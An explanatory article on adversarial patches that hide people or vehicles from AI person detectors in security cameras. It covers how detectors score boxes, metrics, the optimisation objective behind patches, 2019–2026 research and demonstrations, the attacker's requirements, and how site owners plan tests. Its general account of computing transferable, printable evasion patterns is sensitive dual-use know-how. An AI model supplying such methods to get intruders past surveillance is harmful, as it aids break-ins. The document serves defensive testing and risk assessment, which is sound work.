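# Adversarial patches against CCTV and open-space monitoring: the threat and how to test for it

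## How automated cameras detect people, and how a printed pattern interferes

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern computed to make a vision model fail when the pattern appears in a camera's view. An attacker can print it on a placard, garment, poster or vehicle wrap, which is then called the carrier. The idea dates from 2017, and since 2019 researchers have designed patches to disrupt person detection, which many automated security cameras depend on. At sites with these cameras, software examines the video and alerts a guard only when it finds something, so an intruder the software misses may cross the site without anyone looking at the screen.

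A detector is the model that finds people by drawing boxes around objects in an image and giving each box a class and a confidence score. Other software uses these boxes, including trackers that link them from frame to frame and rules that decide when to raise an alarm. A patch that disrupts the detector can therefore disrupt everything after it, though the system may still raise an alarm when the detector misses a box.

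### From pixels to boxes

A detector takes in one image, usually a single frame of video, and outputs a list of boxes. Most detectors do this by scoring a large, fixed set of candidate boxes at many positions, sizes and shapes. YOLOv2, a 2016 member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of fast detectors, divides the image into a grid of cells 32 pixels square and makes five candidates per cell, as *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé) describes. An image 416 pixels square therefore has 13 × 13 × 5, or 845, candidates. Each candidate consists of numbers for the box's position, width and height, an "objectness" score (how likely it is that the box holds any object) and one score for each class the model can detect, such as person, car or dog.

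Nearly all of these candidates cover empty ground or wall and get low scores. The system ignores every detection below a set score, called the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold lets an operator detect more people who are far away or half-hidden, but also produces more boxes around bins and bushes.

Even after that cut, one person usually has several boxes, because neighbouring candidates cover the same body. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score and discards the lower-scoring boxes that overlap it. If three overlapping boxes cover one person with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, only the 0.9 box remains.

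This redundancy makes detectors harder to fool than classifiers, the simpler models that give one label to a whole picture. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, point out that hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one object. If an attack suppresses the highest-scoring one, NMS selects another. To hide a person from the detector, the attacker has to push the scores of all the overlapping candidates below the threshold at once.

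Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the history of the main detector families in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify the contents. Transformer-based detectors, which began with DETR, output one box per object, so the boxes need no merging. A patch computed on one family of detector often works less well on another.

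### Average precision and attack success rate

Testers measure a detector by comparing its boxes with reference boxes, usually drawn by hand. A detection typically counts as correct if its class is right and the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) combines the two across all confidence thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector has an AP of 1, or 100%.

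Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images or trials in which an attack achieves its goal. For an attack meant to hide people, that is the share of people the detector misses at a fixed threshold.

An invented example shows how the two differ. Five images contain one person each, and the person in image 5 is far away. The detector also mistakes a litter bin in image 2 for a person, scoring it 0.50 whether or not anyone carries a patch.

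| Image | Person's score without patch | Person's score with patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | no box |
| 5 | 0.35 | no box |

With the threshold at 0.40 and the patch present, the system misses the people in images 3, 4 and 5, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. Without the patch, it still misses the distant person in image 5, so the failure rate is 20%. The attack gain is the difference, 40 percentage points. A tester who reports only the 60% attributes the miss in image 5 to the patch, when the cause was distance.

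To calculate AP, the tester ranks all the boxes by score and notes the precision each time another real person enters the ranking. With the patch, the top two boxes are people (precision 1 both times), the bin comes third, and the person in image 3 comes fourth, where three of the four boxes are correct (precision 0.75). The two people with no box count as 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55. Without the patch, the same calculation gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.83) / 5, or about 0.97.

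If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.30, the person in image 3 is detected again and the ASR falls to 40%, while the AP stays at 0.55. Wu and colleagues report both measures because success rates are easy to interpret but depend on a hand-chosen threshold. A live camera system runs at a particular threshold, so ASR is closer to what its owner needs to know. AP is more useful for comparing detectors, but only if the images and the overlap rule are the same.

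### How a patch differs from an invisible change and from a plain board

Patches grew out of earlier work on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the classic form, the attacker edits the image file, changing many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. This works for an attacker who controls the file, but it works poorly through a camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) explains that the effect of imperceptible changes quickly fades under real imaging conditions. A printer loses fine detail, the light changes, the lens and sensor have limits, and a walking person turns and bends. Some of the effect can survive, however. The same survey describes a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and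 a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. Those prints were flat, which is a much easier case than a person walking across a car park.

A patch is a visible pattern that covers one part of the scene. It can be as bold as its maker likes, so its effect does not depend on details that a camera would blur away.

A patch also harms detection simply by covering part of the person. To measure this effect, Wu and colleagues digitally pasted rectangular patches, with roughly the proportions of a torso, over people in photographs and ran YOLOv2 on the results. Without a patch, the AP for people was 63.6. It fell to 52.0 with random coloured noise, 48.0 with plain grey, 43.4 with a crop from a Seurat painting that looks rather like the computed pattern, and 10.7 with the computed pattern itself. A plain grey patch would have caused 15.6 of the 52.9 points lost with the computed pattern.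 On one version of Faster R-CNN, the grey patch lowered AP much more, from 82.2 to 50.0. Comparing a patched person only with an uncovered one therefore overstates the pattern's effect, sometimes by a lot.

### Attack goals and access to the model

A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) was an early paper to use both terms for attacks on detectors, and Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep them in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of 11 defences. At a guarded site, a hiding attack could let an intruder go undetected, while an appearing attack could cause false alarms, which can waste a guard's time or teach the guard to ignore a camera. If the alarm rule responds only to people, an attack also counts as hiding when the detector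 still draws a box around a person but labels them as something else, such as "dog".

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on access to the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and its training data. With the model in hand, an attacker can calculate how each pixel of the pattern affects the score.
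- In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's interior, though the attacker may be able to submit images and observe the answers.
- Grey-box attacks lie between these two. The attacker might know the architecture, for example, but not the trained parameters.

White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for studying it, which is to test a system against the worst case. An owner who has a copy of the model can run that test even if no real attacker could. Black-box attackers who can submit images have become efficient, and NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. But someone standing outside a fence usually cannot submit images or read the scores.

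Such an attacker would have to obtain or train a substitute model, compute a white-box patch on it, and hope that the patch transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Transfer happens partly because different models learn similar boundaries between classes, and how well it works varies greatly between pairs of models.

### The objective behind a patch

Most patches of this kind are solutions to an optimisation problem. For a hiding attack, its general form is

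$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,S(A(x,p,t))\,\big] + \lambda\, TV(p)$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *x* is an image from a large collection, and *t* is a random change in viewing conditions. *A* places the changed pattern in the image, and *S* is the score the detector gives to the person. 𝔼 is the average over many images and changes. *TV* measures roughness, and λ sets how much weight smoothness gets relative to attack strength. The attacker searches for the single pattern that gives the lowest average score, with a penalty for roughness, and does not change the detector. Zheng and colleagues write the objective in nearly this form. Nguyen and colleagues fit the surveillance attacks they survey into a similar one, with a "task loss" for the attack and a "physical loss" for what a printer and camera can reproduce.

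Averaging over images makes the pattern universal, meaning that it does not depend on one person, coat or background. Averaging over viewing conditions is called expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. A pattern tuned to a single photograph would probably fail as soon as the camera moved. Including rotated, shrunken, darkened and noisy copies in the average gives the pattern a better chance of surviving those changes on site. This matters for testing because the method optimises the pattern only for the range of conditions its maker included, and gives no assurance that it will work at a steeper camera angle or a greater distance.

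The roughness term, total variation, increases with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low favours larger areas of colour over pixel-sized speckle, which printing and distance would destroy.

Some attacks add a non-printability score, which measures how far each colour in the pattern lies from the nearest printable one. A screen can show colours that ordinary ink cannot match, so a pattern that relies on them will change when printed. The score came from a 2016 attack on face recognition, in which Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames.

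### From a toaster sticker to person detection

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) tried to make classifiers output a chosen label rather than to hide anything. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They explained that a classifier must pick out the most prominent item in a picture, and that the sticker was far more prominent to the model than any real object.

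Brown and colleagues also tested the patch digitally, at random positions in 400 images for each patch size. They compared patches computed on the models under attack with a patch computed on four models and tested on a fifth, using a picture of a real toaster as a control. The computed patches were far more effective than the toaster picture. The printed patch transferred less well to an outside phone app, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. They did not see the patch's visibility as a great obstacle, since many systems run without a person checking every input, and someone who noticed the sticker might take it for art.

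Two years later Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, applied the idea to person detection. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same, whereas a single pattern now had to work on people who differ in build, pose and clothing. The group designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body, and computed it with white-box access to YOLOv2. They tried three optimisation targets: the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of the two.

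The study's measurements used patches pasted digitally onto people in the INRIA test set, a collection of pedestrian photographs. A square of random noise served as the control. The recall figures use a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| On the person | AP (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 94.02 | 87.14 |
| Patch against the class score | 82.08 | 77.58 |
| Patch against both scores | 42.8 | 39.31 |
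| Patch against the objectness score | 25.53 | 26.46 |

The scores in the top row are perfect because Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own boxes on the unpatched images as the reference. The other rows show what share of those original detections remained. The detector lost 73.5% of them with the strongest patch and 12.9% with the noise square, so the computed pattern accounts for about 61 percentage points of the loss. The weakest patch did little better than noise. Targeting the class score tended to make the detector switch to another class. One patch that used both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and "teddy bear" outscored "person".

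The recall column is based on individual still images, so it does not show what share of alarms a surveillance system would still raise, which is how Thys and colleagues described it. A person who crosses a monitored yard appears in many frames, any of which might be enough to trigger an alarm.

The evidence from real cameras was a filmed demonstration, with no count of how often the patch worked. The group filmed people holding a printed patch, judged that it worked "quite well" in general, and noted that its position on the body seemed to matter. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that in the two-minute video a person displaying the patch goes undetected until they flip the board to its blank side. (Its article gives the size as "40 sq cm", but the patch was 40 cm on each side.) *Hiding in Plain Sight*, another news item, mentions the researchers passing the patch back and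 forth. The blank side serves as an informal control because it covers as much of the body as the pattern does. Still, a short clip cannot show how often the patch would fail at other distances, in other light or with other cameras. Wu and colleagues later criticised the study for not measuring distance and distortion and for staying within the white-box setting.

Thys and colleagues also reported that the Leuven patch transferred poorly to completely different architectures such as Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues had more success with their own YOLOv2 patch, which cut the AP of one Faster R-CNN model from 82.2 to 21.5 in digital tests, although the plain grey patch alone cut it to 50.0. Transfer was still weaker between detector families than within one in *AdvSerial* (2026), where a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2, but patches from YOLO models succeeded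 only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN.

### Detectors since 2019

YOLOv2 was three years old when the Leuven group attacked it, and detectors have changed considerably since. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) traces the YOLO line through predictions at several scales, the removal of preset box shapes and, from 2024, versions that work without NMS. It also describes a preview of YOLO27, whose larger models use transformer decoding, so the name YOLO no longer identifies a single kind of detector. Ultralytics, its developer, describes YOLO27 as unreleased in its documentation.

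Jocher and colleagues at Ultralytics built YOLO26 with two output stages. One scores 8,400 candidates, about ten times as many as YOLOv2 makes for a 416-pixel image, and merges them with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The other skips the merging and returns at most 300 detections. Their paper describes the NMS-free stage as the default, but Ultralytics' current documentation lists NMS as the default, so a tester needs to know the actual settings as well as the version number. The argument that a person is hard to erase because other candidates remain when a patch suppresses the best one fits the first stage well. It is less clear how far it holds for the second, which is trained to give one box per object.

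YOLO26's 8,400 candidates also contain only box coordinates and class scores. They no longer include the separate objectness score that the strongest Leuven patch targeted, so the 2019 results are weak evidence of how that printed pattern would perform against a camera system bought today.

A newer design does not by itself protect a detector from an attacker who computes a new patch for it. Zheng and colleagues attacked 11 detectors with white-box patches made for each, in digital tests with no defence in place. YOLOv7, from 2022, kept an average AP of 65.1 for people, well above YOLOv2's 21.7. But Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector also newer than YOLOv2, fell to 4.6, the lowest of the 11.

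## Judging whether the threat is real enough to test for

Zheng and colleagues had a copy of every detector they attacked. An intruder seldom has one, and must rely on a printed patch seen from wherever the camera is mounted. Before paying for a test, a site's owner has to judge how well the laboratory attack would work under those conditions and whether anyone has a reason to try it.

People who consider patches a practical threat argue that printing one is cheap and that an attacker only has to walk into view, without access to the camera or its network. They add that many commercial systems use detector families that anyone can download and study, that the owner gets no warning when the software misses someone, and that sites relying on software have fewer people watching the screens. Sceptics reply that the patterns are conspicuous, that attackers rarely know which model they face, that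 there are easier ways to avoid a camera, and that people can still look at the footage.

### The demonstrations of 2026

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, said he had beaten a camera made by Flock Safety, a US company whose roadside cameras photograph vehicles and read their number plates. Swearingen runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to defeat detection software. He and the car channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of these patterns and driven it past the camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

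Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, from September, gives a less flattering account of Donut Media's test. With no wrap on the car, the software was more than 90% confident that it saw a vehicle. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them. Swearingen says the camera does not save a photo when its confidence is below 75%, but that figure is his, not Flock's.

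Carscoops mentions no run with a plain wrap over the same body and windows. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them in plain grey might also have lowered the score. The test shows that a heavily covered car can escape this camera, but not how much the pattern contributed or how often the result would repeat.

The other well-documented demonstration is a shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes, sold by the German artist Simon Weckert. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing before a camera that ran a YOLO detector and holding the shirt in front of his body. The box labelled "person" disappeared. It came back when he pulled the shirt away and disappeared again when he raised it. Turning the effect on and off is better evidence than a single photograph. But Koebler held the shirt up, which keeps the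 pattern flatter than wearing it would, and he does not mention trying a plain shirt. Weckert's own material, also using YOLO, shows the shirt worn in public, with boxes around the passers-by but not the wearer.

Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin square. He told Koebler that he could not be certain whether it worked on them, because he did not know what technology they used. He also could not have tried it on the system in live use. On 6 September, Berlin's interior ministry told a member of the city's parliament that trial operation had not yet begun (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, 2026, *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften*). The 30 cameras went live on 28 October, according to Schwarzbeck (2026, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*). Siebert (2026, *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am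 Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt*) says they started in early November, with a four-week trial phase.

Weckert writes in *Digital Camouflage* (2026), his page about the work, that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that no pattern defeats every system under every condition.

Roke, a British technology company, assessed for a customer how easily adversarial techniques could fool AI used in applications such as video surveillance, and demonstrated patches in the customer's own operational environment. The patches went on roads, walls, clothing and bags, and made image classifiers report things that were not there, which is closer to an appearing attack than to hiding a person. Roke's account is evidence that at least one organisation took the risk seriously enough to commission the work, but it gives no success rates, so it is little help in judging how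 great the risk is.

Academic tests with printed patches tend to sound more decisive. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers walked about within a camera's range. The researchers, who chose the detector, the scenes and the patch, reported that the detector found the volunteers when they wore no patch and failed completely when they wore one. By contrast, the paper on REAP, a benchmark that places patches on photographs of real road signs under realistic lighting and angles, concluded that patches may be less of a threat than earlier work had suggested.

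Together, the demonstrations show that a printed pattern can defeat a real camera running a known detector at close range. None shows a person crossing a protected site past a commercial system without raising an alarm.

### What an attacker has to have

An attacker can use a patch without touching the camera or the network. This avoids the step at which many other attacks on a security system fail, and it leaves no login or altered file for an investigator to find. But an intruder who cannot see the detector's scores cannot tell whether the patch is working. The first real test is the intrusion itself, when a failure may bring the police. Someone who can buy the same product, or who works for a firm that installs it, can rehearse beforehand and is much more dangerous.

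Cost is a minor obstacle for an attacker. Weckert's garment is priced at $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. The skill required has fallen too, since Weckert is an artist and trained the pattern with software that researchers had released openly. A full car wrap costs far more and takes longer to fit, as Carscoops points out, but it would still be a small expense for someone planning to steal from a warehouse.

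An attacker who knows which detector is in use has a large advantage, because it is harder to find a pattern that works on an unknown one. Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He says he has beaten every model he has tested, and calls beating a single one "a solved problem for me". He is still looking for one pattern that works across many models, because a pattern that beats one often fails on the others. *AdvSerial* also reports weak transfer between detector families.

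An attacker who guessed that the detector was some kind of YOLO would be right at a good number of guarded sites. Weckert chose YOLO because many commercial cameras run some version of it, and customer stories from its developer, Ultralytics, support this. One customer is Videologic Analytics, a video-surveillance firm that serves more than 4,000 certified security companies in Spain and whose clients include the guarding companies Prosegur and Securitas. Another, Camerite, uses YOLO for tasks that range from detecting perimeter intrusion at an industrial site to counting vehicles for a municipal monitoring centre. These are a vendor's success stories, so they don't establish what share of the market uses YOLO.

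The attacker's guess at the model may still not be close enough. Camerite trains and adapts its models, and an adapted model's parameters differ from those of the public version. A patch computed on the public version may lose some or most of its effect on the adapted one, and an owner can only find out how much by testing it.

Keeping the model secret makes a white-box attack harder, but it is not the reliable protection many owners hope for. Berlin's interior ministry, the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, named the contractor for Kottbusser Tor, adesso, and the software supplier, Staige, but withheld further technical details because they could reveal weaknesses and ways to attack. In the same answer, it defended its decision not to commission an outside study by saying that the product is established, available on the German market and already used by many other customers. More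 people can get a copy of a product that sells widely, so its model is harder to keep secret.

Secret details of a surveillance system can also leak. In August 2026 hackers attacked Berlin's administration and then published nearly 1.5 million files, including the technical specification for a separate police project to guard public buildings with AI cameras. Kurz (2026), in *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen*, used the specification to describe what should set off the system's alarms. An intruder could learn from those alarm rules which behaviour to avoid, even though a specification is not a copy of the model.

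Software updates are another difficulty for the attacker. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater". He argues that nobody has tested it seriously, and that even a garment that passed a test might stop working when the software changes. He was writing about face recognition, but the point about updates also applies to person detection. Weckert accepts it and plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. Updates are also a problem for the system's owner, because a system that resisted a patch may no longer do so after the supplier changes the model.

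### What happens after a miss

Covering a lens or cutting a cable often sets off a fault warning, but failing to detect a person does not, because the software's output is the same as for an empty scene. Even an observer at the scene may be unable to tell what happened. On the day after the opening ceremony at Kottbusser Tor, Schwarzbeck watched a scuffle over a bag of medicines, and no police intervened. He could not say whether the cameras had failed to capture it properly, the software had classified it as harmless, or an officer had seen it and chosen not to act. No patch was involved, but a patch would add another possible cause, and nobody outside the control room can narrow these causes down.

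Supporters of these systems often answer that a person remains in charge, which is true in a sense. At its Dortmund headquarters, adesso uses a Staige system that alerts security staff when it finds an anomaly in the live video, and the staff decide what to do. Kurz describes the same arrangement in the specification for Berlin's guarded buildings, which calls for an officer to look at every suspicious situation the software reports.

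But the officer checks the video only after an alarm. That works well against an appearing attack, because a person can see at once that the reported "intruder" is a picture on a wall. It does nothing against a hiding attack, because there is no alarm to prompt the check. Human review therefore protects a site from hiding attacks only if somebody also watches the video when there is no alarm.

Fewer police officers may guard Berlin's public buildings in future. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports that the authorities want the cameras there to relieve police, and that about 400 officers are tied up in guarding buildings. In a report to the city's parliament in May, *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026), the interior ministry said that operational policing would get no extra staff for its two AI camera projects and that existing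 officers would take on the work. The ministry planned to test the system at the buildings from December 2026 to February 2027 and then run a live trial until November 2027, so the city still has time to learn how much the software misses before it moves any officers.

The remaining safeguard is the recording. A patch does not stop a camera from filming, as TechSpot notes, and a person in a strange shirt is easy to spot once somebody looks. If a burglary is discovered the next morning, the footage may be enough to identify the burglar. It does not help if the alarm was meant to get a guard to the door in time.

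Some cameras do not record continuously. Flock Safety says its plate readers take still images of vehicles when motion triggers them. If a pattern keeps such a camera from triggering, as seems to have happened with the fully covered Yaris, there may be no picture to review. An owner should find out whether the system records all the time or only when the software detects something, because the sceptic's point about footage depends on it.

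### Easier ways to avoid a camera

People who object to cameras have mostly chosen cruder methods than adversarial patches. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy street a few times a week and uses a roof rake to hold a yellow sign in front of a Flock camera. This works whatever detector is used and needs no computation. Others have damaged the cameras. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) found people trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns.

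An intruder may not need any equipment to evade detection. *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots*, a 2024 DEF CON talk by Jacob Shams of Ben-Gurion University, examined places in a camera's view where a pedestrian's distance and angle make detectors less confident. His group tested five detectors on footage from three public places. With YOLOv3 at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, choosing the path with the lowest confidence cut the highest score along the way by 0.10 and the average by 0.16. Such modest reductions are mainly a danger where detection is already marginal. Someone who would otherwise score 0.45 drops to 0.35 and may go undetected, while someone at 0.90 still scores 0.80, well above most thresholds.

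This comparison is the sceptics' best argument, and it affects what a site's owner should fix first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a yard's cameras raise no alarm for 30 of every 100 people who walk along the hedge without a patch, and for 35 of every 100 who carry one. The patch adds 5 percentage points to a failure rate that is already unacceptable, so the owner should move a camera or cut the hedge before worrying about patches. If the figures were 1 and 35, the patch would cause nearly all the misses among people carrying one, and better camera positions would not remove them.

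Simpler methods also have drawbacks for the attacker. A sign in front of the lens blocks the view, which may cause an alarm, and a broken camera brings a repair crew. Many sites use cameras to protect open ground, where there are no walls to hide behind. A patch lets someone cross that ground in full view. It therefore becomes more attractive as a site fixes its other weaknesses, so well-designed sites have more reason to test for patches than badly designed ones.

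How much a conspicuous pattern hinders an attacker depends on who is there to see it. Carscoops' reporter thought the wrapped Yaris would be easy to pick out among a million other cars. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes instead that papers, posters, tablets and phones blend readily into everyday surroundings. Both can be right, depending on the setting. A loud shirt in a city square or a poster in a station attracts no suspicion, but a person carrying a large printed board towards a substation would alarm anyone who saw it. If the substation is unstaffed at night, nobody would be there to notice. A bright pattern is a serious handicap only where people are watching, and those sites don't depend on the software alone.

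### Motives for using a patch

The people behind the 2026 demonstrations have publicly explained why they made their patterns, and none mentions breaking in anywhere. Swearingen calls privacy a fundamental right and wants to let people "opt out of being tracked". He told reporters he had felt uneasy at a protest because cameras might be following the participants. Weckert's work is art and protest. He writes that it is "not a tool for evading the police", and that wearing the shirt in public signals that not everyone consents to being read by machines. Roke makes patches to help its clients learn about their own weaknesses.

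People with these motives want different things from a pattern. A protester wears the shirt partly to be noticed by other people. Someone who cares about privacy gains a little every time a camera misses them, so a garment that works half the time is worth having. An intruder needs the pattern to work at every distance and angle on the walk from the fence to the door, because a single detection may be enough to raise the alarm. A shirt that works in a close-range demonstration for a reporter may fall well short of what an intruder needs.

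But anyone can buy such a garment, including a burglar, whatever the maker's motive. Fast Company reports that noRecognition planned runs of 50 of each garment and had raised more than $40,000 from a crowdfunding campaign with a goal of $5,000. The campaign also makes accidental misses more likely, because people who wear the patterns every day will walk past cameras they know nothing about. Most will be doing nothing that should raise an alarm, but a few may need one. If someone in a patterned shirt collapses in front of a camera meant to detect people lying on the ground, a miss harms them regardless of why they bought the shirt.

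None of the coverage by Koebler, TechSpot, Fast Company or Carscoops mentions a crime in which someone used a patch against a surveillance system. This is some evidence that burglars do not yet find patches useful, because investigators usually look at the video after a theft, and an intruder carrying a strange printed board would probably make the news. The evidence is weaker for patterned clothing, which an investigator might not recognise as an attack, and for intrusions that nobody discovered. For now, an owner should treat intrusion with a patch as technically plausible but with no known cases.

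### Where a miss would cost most

The harm from missing a person depends more on what else would reveal them than on how advanced the cameras are. Deployments in Berlin illustrate the range. The city's guarding project covers the Altes Stadthaus, which houses the interior ministry, the Berliner Rathaus (city hall) and the Jewish Museum. On the underground, the transport operator BVG has installed 80 cameras, which raised 44 alarms about people in the track area in just over two months, according to The Berliner. The table also includes Kottbusser Tor, a plate reader and the remote energy sites that some of Videologic's customers protect.

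| Deployment | What one missed detection could cost | What might still reveal the person or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded public building | An attacker reaches a closed area | Officers still on site; alarms for damaged fences or gates |
| Underground tracks | A train hits someone | The driver, staff or passengers |
| Remote energy site | Theft or damage before anyone arrives | Other sensors, if there are any; otherwise the recording |
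| Kottbusser Tor | Help comes late to a fight or a collapse | Passers-by, patrols, the police station on the square |
| Roadside plate reader | One vehicle is missing from the records | Other cameras along the route |

The remote site has the most to lose relative to its other protection. Nobody is there, any person's presence should raise the alarm, and a guard may need half an hour to respond. The guarded buildings are better protected today, but they would become more like the remote site if the city withdrew officers before it knew what the software missed. According to Kurz, the specification requires the system to detect damage to fences and gates. That alarm might still go off when the software fails to detect the person who did the damage.

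Kottbusser Tor prompted Weckert's shirt, but a hiding attack would probably achieve less there than in an empty yard, because the square is full of people and the software looks for fights and people on the ground, not for anyone present. It is not publicly known whether a pattern that defeats a person detector would also disrupt the analysis of movement. The ministry plans for the police and the contractor to evaluate the system together, and only they are in a position to find out, by including patches in their tests.

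### Conditions for testing

A site should test its system against patches when all of these are true:

- The alarm depends on software detecting a person or vehicle, and no guard, fence sensor, thermal camera or other independent check covers the same ground.
- One undetected entry could do harm that a recording found the next day would not put right.
- Someone could bring a large printed pattern into view without another person stopping them.
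- An attacker could plausibly obtain the detector or a close relative of it. An owner who cannot find out which detector the product uses should assume that this is so.
- The system already detects ordinary people reliably across the whole zone. If it does not, the owner should repair that first.

The operator of a site with regular patrols and little worth stealing can reasonably put off testing. The operator should reconsider before cutting the patrols, making the software the only source of alarms, or storing anything worth planning a theft for.

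## Describing the site, the camera system and the attacker

Before testing, an owner should write down exactly what is being tested. A patch's success depends on the camera position, the software version and the alarm rule, so a result without that description is of little use to anyone who reads it a year later.

British security guidance has a suitable document for this, the operational requirement. *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017), from the government body CPNI (now NPSA), divides it into two levels. Level 1 describes the site, the assets, the threats and their probability, the consequences of a loss, the vulnerable areas and the criteria for success. Level 2 covers a single security measure, such as the cameras, and becomes the basis for commissioning and testing it. According to ProtectUK, a British police website, the document should also state what information each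 camera must provide at its location. For a patch test, the owner also has to describe the stages inside the software and an attacker who designs images to defeat them.

The example site is a fictional freight yard that stores loaded trailers overnight. Nobody should be inside the fence between 20:00 and 06:00. Fixed cameras watch a strip of open ground between the fence and the trailers. Each camera produces images 3,840 pixels wide and has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. The software shrinks the images to 640 pixels wide and passes five frames per second to the detector. An intruder carries a patch 40 cm square and takes about ten seconds to cross the strip, between 5 and 40 metres from the camera. An operator in a remote control room sees the video only after an alarm, and a guard needs 25 minutes to arrive.

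### From the lens to the operator

The camera alters a patch's appearance before any software looks for people. The lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise, and a processor in the camera adjusts colour, contrast and sharpness. Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* that earlier attack methods overlooked this stage, which made the attacks unstable and hard to reproduce. They computed their patch against a simulated camera processor whose settings kept changing to weaken it. The patch hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four smartphones. An owner therefore can't rely on the camera to stop a patch from working. A new camera or new image settings may well change the result, though, so the description should include the camera and its image settings.

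Compression matters if the video is sent to a server before analysis, because it discards fine detail to save bandwidth. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) tested a patch against several detectors after saving it as a JPEG file and reloading it. The success rate fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the detector, but remained between 78% and 94%. That test compressed only the patch, as a still image, so it is weak evidence about heavily compressed video. Software inside the camera usually receives the image before compression, so the same patch could perform differently there.

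For the same reason, a tester should not assume that a recording matches what the detector received. CPNI warns that a system may record at a lower quality or frame rate than the live view, and that some recorders compress footage further as it ages.

Next the software shrinks the image. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* explains that resizing weakens an attack by mixing neighbouring colours and smoothing out fine patterns, much as distance does. In the freight yard, each pixel that reaches the detector replaces a six-by-six block of camera pixels. The tester therefore needs the detector's input size as well as the camera's resolution. Some systems instead cut the image into tiles and analyse each one separately, which preserves more detail of distant people and of any patch they carry.

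A patch can make the detector drop a person's box, change its label or add a box where nobody is standing. The owner should ask the supplier which detector and version the system uses, what confidence threshold it applies, how it merges boxes and whether the supplier retrained the model. A tracker then links the detector's boxes over time. It may keep following a person through a few frames in which the detector misses them, which works against the attacker, or it may lose the person and assign a new identity when the detector finds them again.

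The alarm rule adds further conditions. Axis, a Swedish camera maker, lists many of them in the 2026 manual for its AXIS Object Analytics software. A person must move for at least two seconds in a somewhat upright position, with their feet inside the detection area. They must also fill at least 4% of the image height, though Axis recommends 8% because 4% is enough only in perfect conditions. In the freight yard, a standing person 40 metres away fills about 7% of the height of a widescreen image, so the far end of the strip is marginal by that standard even without a patch.

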